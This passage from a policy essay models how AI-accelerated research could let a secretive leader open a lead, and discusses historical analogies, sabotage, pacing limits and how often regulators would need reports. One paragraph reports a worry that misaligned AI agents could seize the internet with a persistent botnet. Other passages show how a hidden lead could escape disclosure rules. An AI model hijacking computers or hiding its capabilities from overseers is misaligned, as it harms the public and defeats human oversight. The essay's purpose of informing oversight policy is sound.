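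The model does not include secrecy. The simplest way to add it would be to raise *λ*, since a leader that hides its methods leaks less. But a hidden leader can't deploy its best AI across the economy, so it would learn nothing from customers and earn little from the technology directly. That would weaken the two loops that let a leader pull away when *λ* is negative. The leader would have to rely mainly on its AI's ability to improve itself, with funding from elsewhere.

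## How long secrecy would have to last to matter

A secret speed-up adds to the lead every day it lasts. Suppose the leader's research runs at *m* times the normal speed while the follower's stays at the normal speed. In *T* years, the leader makes *mT* years of normal progress and the follower makes *T*, so the lead grows by (*m* − 1)*T* years of normal progress.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. The table shows how long a leader would have to keep its secret to add four years to its lead, and how long a follower with the same speed-up would then need to make the same progress.

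| Research speed-up | Secrecy needed to add four years of normal progress | Time for a follower with the same speed-up to make four years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 16 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 10 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 at first, doubling every three months | 9 months | 8 months |

In the last row the speed-up rises smoothly, and the number of years of normal progress added after *T* years of secrecy is (2^(4*T*) − 1)/(2 ln 2) − *T*. The first three months add less than six months of normal progress. A full year adds almost ten years, more than half of it in the last three months.

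A secret that lasts six months adds four years to a lead only if the leader's research runs at nine times the normal speed, and one that lasts three months requires 17 times the normal speed. AI has so far sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of perhaps 1.8. At that rate, adding four years to the lead would take five years, or ten if the follower had a speed-up of 1.4 over the same period.

These times are very sensitive to errors in *m*, because the formula subtracts 1 from it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate for Anthropic. A leader would need 13 years of secrecy to add four years of progress at the bottom of that range, and two years of secrecy at the top.

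The right-hand column repeats the fixed-delay result. After five months at ten times the normal speed, a leader is four years ahead of a follower that never speeds up, but only about five months ahead of one that then gets the same speed-up.

### How much is four years?

AI can improve a lot in four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, notes that GPT-4 came out around four years after GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. Much of that improvement came from bigger computing budgets, which a company doesn't get just by automating its research. At a threefold gain a year, better algorithms alone would make the same chips 81 times as productive after four years. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after the main phase of training add another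 threefold gain a year. If so, the combined gain over four years would be about 6,600-fold.

That lead is still much smaller than the 20 to 30 years of superiority that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner took from military history. To add 30 years of normal progress to its lead during six months of secrecy, a leader would have to advance at 61 times the normal pace. At 10 times the normal pace, it would have to keep the secret for three years and four months. The comparison is loose, because the 30 years refer to technology in general, and nobody knows how many years of AI progress would give the same advantage in a war.

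### What the atomic monopoly achieved

The United States gained surprisingly little from its four years as the only nuclear power. For most of that time it had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), counts two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. All 50 were unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers, all in one group in New Mexico, could carry them.

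The hardest test of the American atomic monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but these ones couldn't carry atomic weapons. The United States and its allies flew in food and coal rather than force their way through on the ground, and the Soviet Union gave up the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transports, but it didn't prevent the blockade. Nor had it prevented the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

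American officers also doubted that the bomb would win a war. In May 1949, a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Few American leaders were willing to start such a war without provocation.

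Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared looking weak. The bomb thus gave the United States some influence over Soviet behavior, but far from dominance.

The United States was safe from nuclear retaliation only while it had few bombs. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, but an American attack would have risked a nuclear response. A secret leader in AI would have the same problem if its advantage depended on making things in quantity. It would not have this problem with software, since it could run as many copies of its best model as its chips allowed.

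### Turning capability into power

The strongest reason to doubt that a few months of secrecy would be enough is that research is only part of the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, they think AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing the vaccine, making it and getting American authorization took another 11 months, even with governments pushing to speed up the process.

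Factories take years to build and bring to full production too. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. If a project with a speed-up of 10 had to wait three years for a plant like that, its AI research would gain another 27 years on a normal-speed follower, but it would have no new bombers until the end of the wait. AI might help to build the plant faster, but nobody knows by how much.

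In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen to the top by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, and much less by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it had a broad base of engineers and spread machine tools and standardized parts across many industries. The process took decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that diffusion lags decades behind innovation in safety-critical uses. If Ding is right, a secret lead is nearly the worst kind to have, because people can't adopt a technology they don't know exists.

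A leader in AI research may not need a stronger economy to gain power over others. European states had conquered most of the Americas by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in about two years, though local allies and a smallpox epidemic contributed greatly. Taking over a government or crippling an opponent might require fewer new products and less public cooperation than raising national income.

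Hacking is the most plausible shortcut, as Aschenbrenner argued, because it needs no factories or clinical trials. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company or state with the same ability could presumably use it on purpose. It is less clear whether it could then coerce other countries, since they could disconnect important systems, restore old ones and, if they had nuclear weapons, threaten to use them.

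Mateusz, who wrote about decisive advantages for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. These failures qualify Aschenbrenner's example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition had the much narrower aim of driving an army out of Kuwait. In 2003, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks but then spent years failing to control the country. A technological lead seems to help much more in winning battles than in ruling people, at least when the winner tries to limit how many it kills.

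The leader's own decisions would also take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the twentieth century running ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology speeds up and people don't, the effect is similar to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but a cautious government that discovered it had a five-month lead might well take all five months to decide how to use it.

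Months of secrecy could be enough for a leader that meant to do harm, had planned how to do it and could act through computers alone. Years seems more realistic for a leader that needed many new weapons, a richer economy or the consent of its own institutions. The lead might also be limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and hacking, and not include diplomacy or strategy. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, an open-ended task, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

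### What rivals do when they suspect a lead

Rivals who suspect they are falling behind will act on that suspicion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's project rather than let it reach a dominant position. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying, then covertly corrupt a training run or attack a data center's power supply, and finally bomb the data center. They think the great powers are already in this position, and that the threat of sabotage should deter any of them from seeking dominance.

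Sabotage does more damage when the leader's research is faster. If an attack stops all work for a month, a leader working at 10 times the normal speed loses ten months of normal progress, while one working at twice the normal speed loses two. Theft helps the follower even more, since it can close most of the gap at once. A follower that can't do either can start a crash program, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

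Deterrence is weakest against a secret lead, since a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. The forecaster Peter Wildeford makes a broader version of this criticism in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable and both sides know what the response would be, but AI progress is gradual and hard for outsiders to see. Nobody can say just when a rival has gone too far or be confident that sabotage would set it back for long. Sabotage also takes time to prepare. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, took years to develop. If a leader can make four years of progress in five months, rivals have five months to notice, agree on what they have seen and act.

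Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that large AI projects are hard to hide. Data centers use enormous amounts of power and are visible from space, and they think companies' security is poor enough that foreign spies would know a good deal about what happens inside. I. J. Good's colleagues kept a codebreaking operation secret for decades, but it needed far less electricity. Satellite images can't show whether the chips are serving customers or doing research, and a leader could switch from one to the other without building anything.

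Poor information could also cause attacks on projects that have no great lead. The United States misjudged both the bomber and missile races in the 1950s, despite strong reasons to get them right. Mateusz warns that China might strike first if it believed an American project was close to a decisive advantage. Suspicion alone could be enough, so secrecy puts the leader at risk even when it has nothing to hide.

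Attacks can also speed up the program they are meant to stop. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq was only drifting toward a nuclear weapons capability before the raid, and that afterward Saddam Hussein committed serious resources to a secret weapons program. The new program was based instead on enriching uranium, at sites that were harder to find. A state that bombed a rival's data center might similarly gain some months, then face a more determined rival with a better hidden program.

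### Using a lead to slow down

A leader could also use its lead to work on safety. If it paused development completely, a lead of four years of normal progress would last four years against a follower moving at normal speed, but only five months against one moving ten times faster. If it instead slowed to the follower's speed, it could keep its lead indefinitely, but its AI would continue to advance during the safety work. Secrecy makes both choices riskier because the follower might already have caught up without the leader knowing.

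Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). China's best released models trail America's by three to nine months, and leading American companies are closer to each other than that. A company that paused alone for a year would use up even a nine-month lead. This is presumably why his September plan relies on others slowing down too. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

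In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the wait may grow. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

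A 14-day wait would set a leader back only a little. If the new model would raise the research speed-up from 2 to 3, the leader would lose two weeks of normal progress. The effect on compounding is larger if every generation has to wait. In the example from Burtsev's model, three-month cycles let an extra gain grow about fivefold in a year. A 14-day wait in each cycle would cut that to about fourfold, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold. That assumes companies can't use the wait to shorten the next cycle, though they would certainly try.

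OpenAI has suggested limiting capability instead of time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on "common limits", each of which they would cross only once they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. One measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures but objected that perplexity leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies under a perplexity limit would put more effort into that stage.

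In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that general ability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75%). A perplexity limit might therefore halve the pace of progress at best. A leader with a speed-up of 4 would still move at twice the normal speed, and its lead over a normal-speed follower would grow by one year of progress every year instead of three. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over to the closed frontier, particularly once companies could only put their effort into improving models at fixed perplexity.

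Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that slows everyone equally leaves the leader in front. The proposal may still be sincere, and keeping the lead may be what makes a leader willing to accept a limit, but followers will have less reason to like it. A secret leader would have the most to gain, because it could sign an agreement based on publicly known capabilities when its own were already well beyond them. A pacing agreement therefore needs to cover unreleased models, and someone has to be able to check them.

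### How often would anyone need to look?

If a regulator wants to find out about a hidden lead before it becomes large, the interval between reports on research speed-ups has to be shorter than the time in the first table. The delay in publishing matters too, because each report describes the company on some earlier date. Just before a new report comes out, the newest information is as old as the interval plus the delay. This table shows how much a leader could add to its lead in that time, if each report takes a month to appear and the follower does research at the normal speed.

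| Research speed-up | Annual reports | Quarterly reports | Monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 2.2 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 4.3 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 9.8 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| 2 at first, doubling every three months | 12.7 years | 9 months | 3 months |

Annual reports would be enough if the speed-up stayed at 2. In the last row, however, the speed-up starts at 2 and rises, and the leader would add four years of progress well before the next annual report was due. Nobody can rule out that kind of acceleration, so annual reports already seem too infrequent. Quarterly reports are adequate for now, but at a speed-up of 10 they would leave a regulator only about five or six weeks to respond before the lead had grown by four years. Monthly reports would leave more than three months. If one year of extra progress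 is already dangerous, the permitted times are a quarter as long, and even monthly reports would come too late at a speed-up of 10.

A one-month delay is optimistic for any report that outsiders have checked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. METR published its review 16 weeks after that date, on November 5. With that delay and a tenfold speed-up, a leader could add five years of progress under quarterly reviews and three and a half under monthly ones. Cutting the delay would help more than asking for reviews more often.

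Some current rules come close to requiring timely disclosure of a secret research lead, though they were not written for that purpose. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The interval is about right, and the rule covers hidden models. However, the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, so a company could report faithfully without ever disclosing how much AI has sped up its research. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for updated reports at least every six months on a developer's most capable models on the market, so a model that is never released could escape those updates. When Anthropic revised its scaling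 policy in February 2026, it promised a risk report every three to six months.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. These could reveal a hidden speed-up, but they are not the same as regular reporting of figures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

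Embedded evaluators would see a jump in research speed when the staff did, and could report it once the speed passed an agreed level, such as 3 or 5, instead of waiting for a scheduled quarterly report. Companies already have ways to measure research speed. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covers one set that Anthropic proposed in September.

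Reports can themselves reveal useful information to rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals, but METR had kept the right to announce the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. An arrangement like this lets a company keep its methods from rivals while someone outside knows how fast it is moving.

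Public disclosures can still be too vague to be useful. In its August report, Anthropic told the public only that the speed-up was still below 2, while the private version, Brinsa reports, gave a central estimate just under 2. A number with a range, and the date it refers to, would be much more useful for working out how fast a hidden lead is growing.
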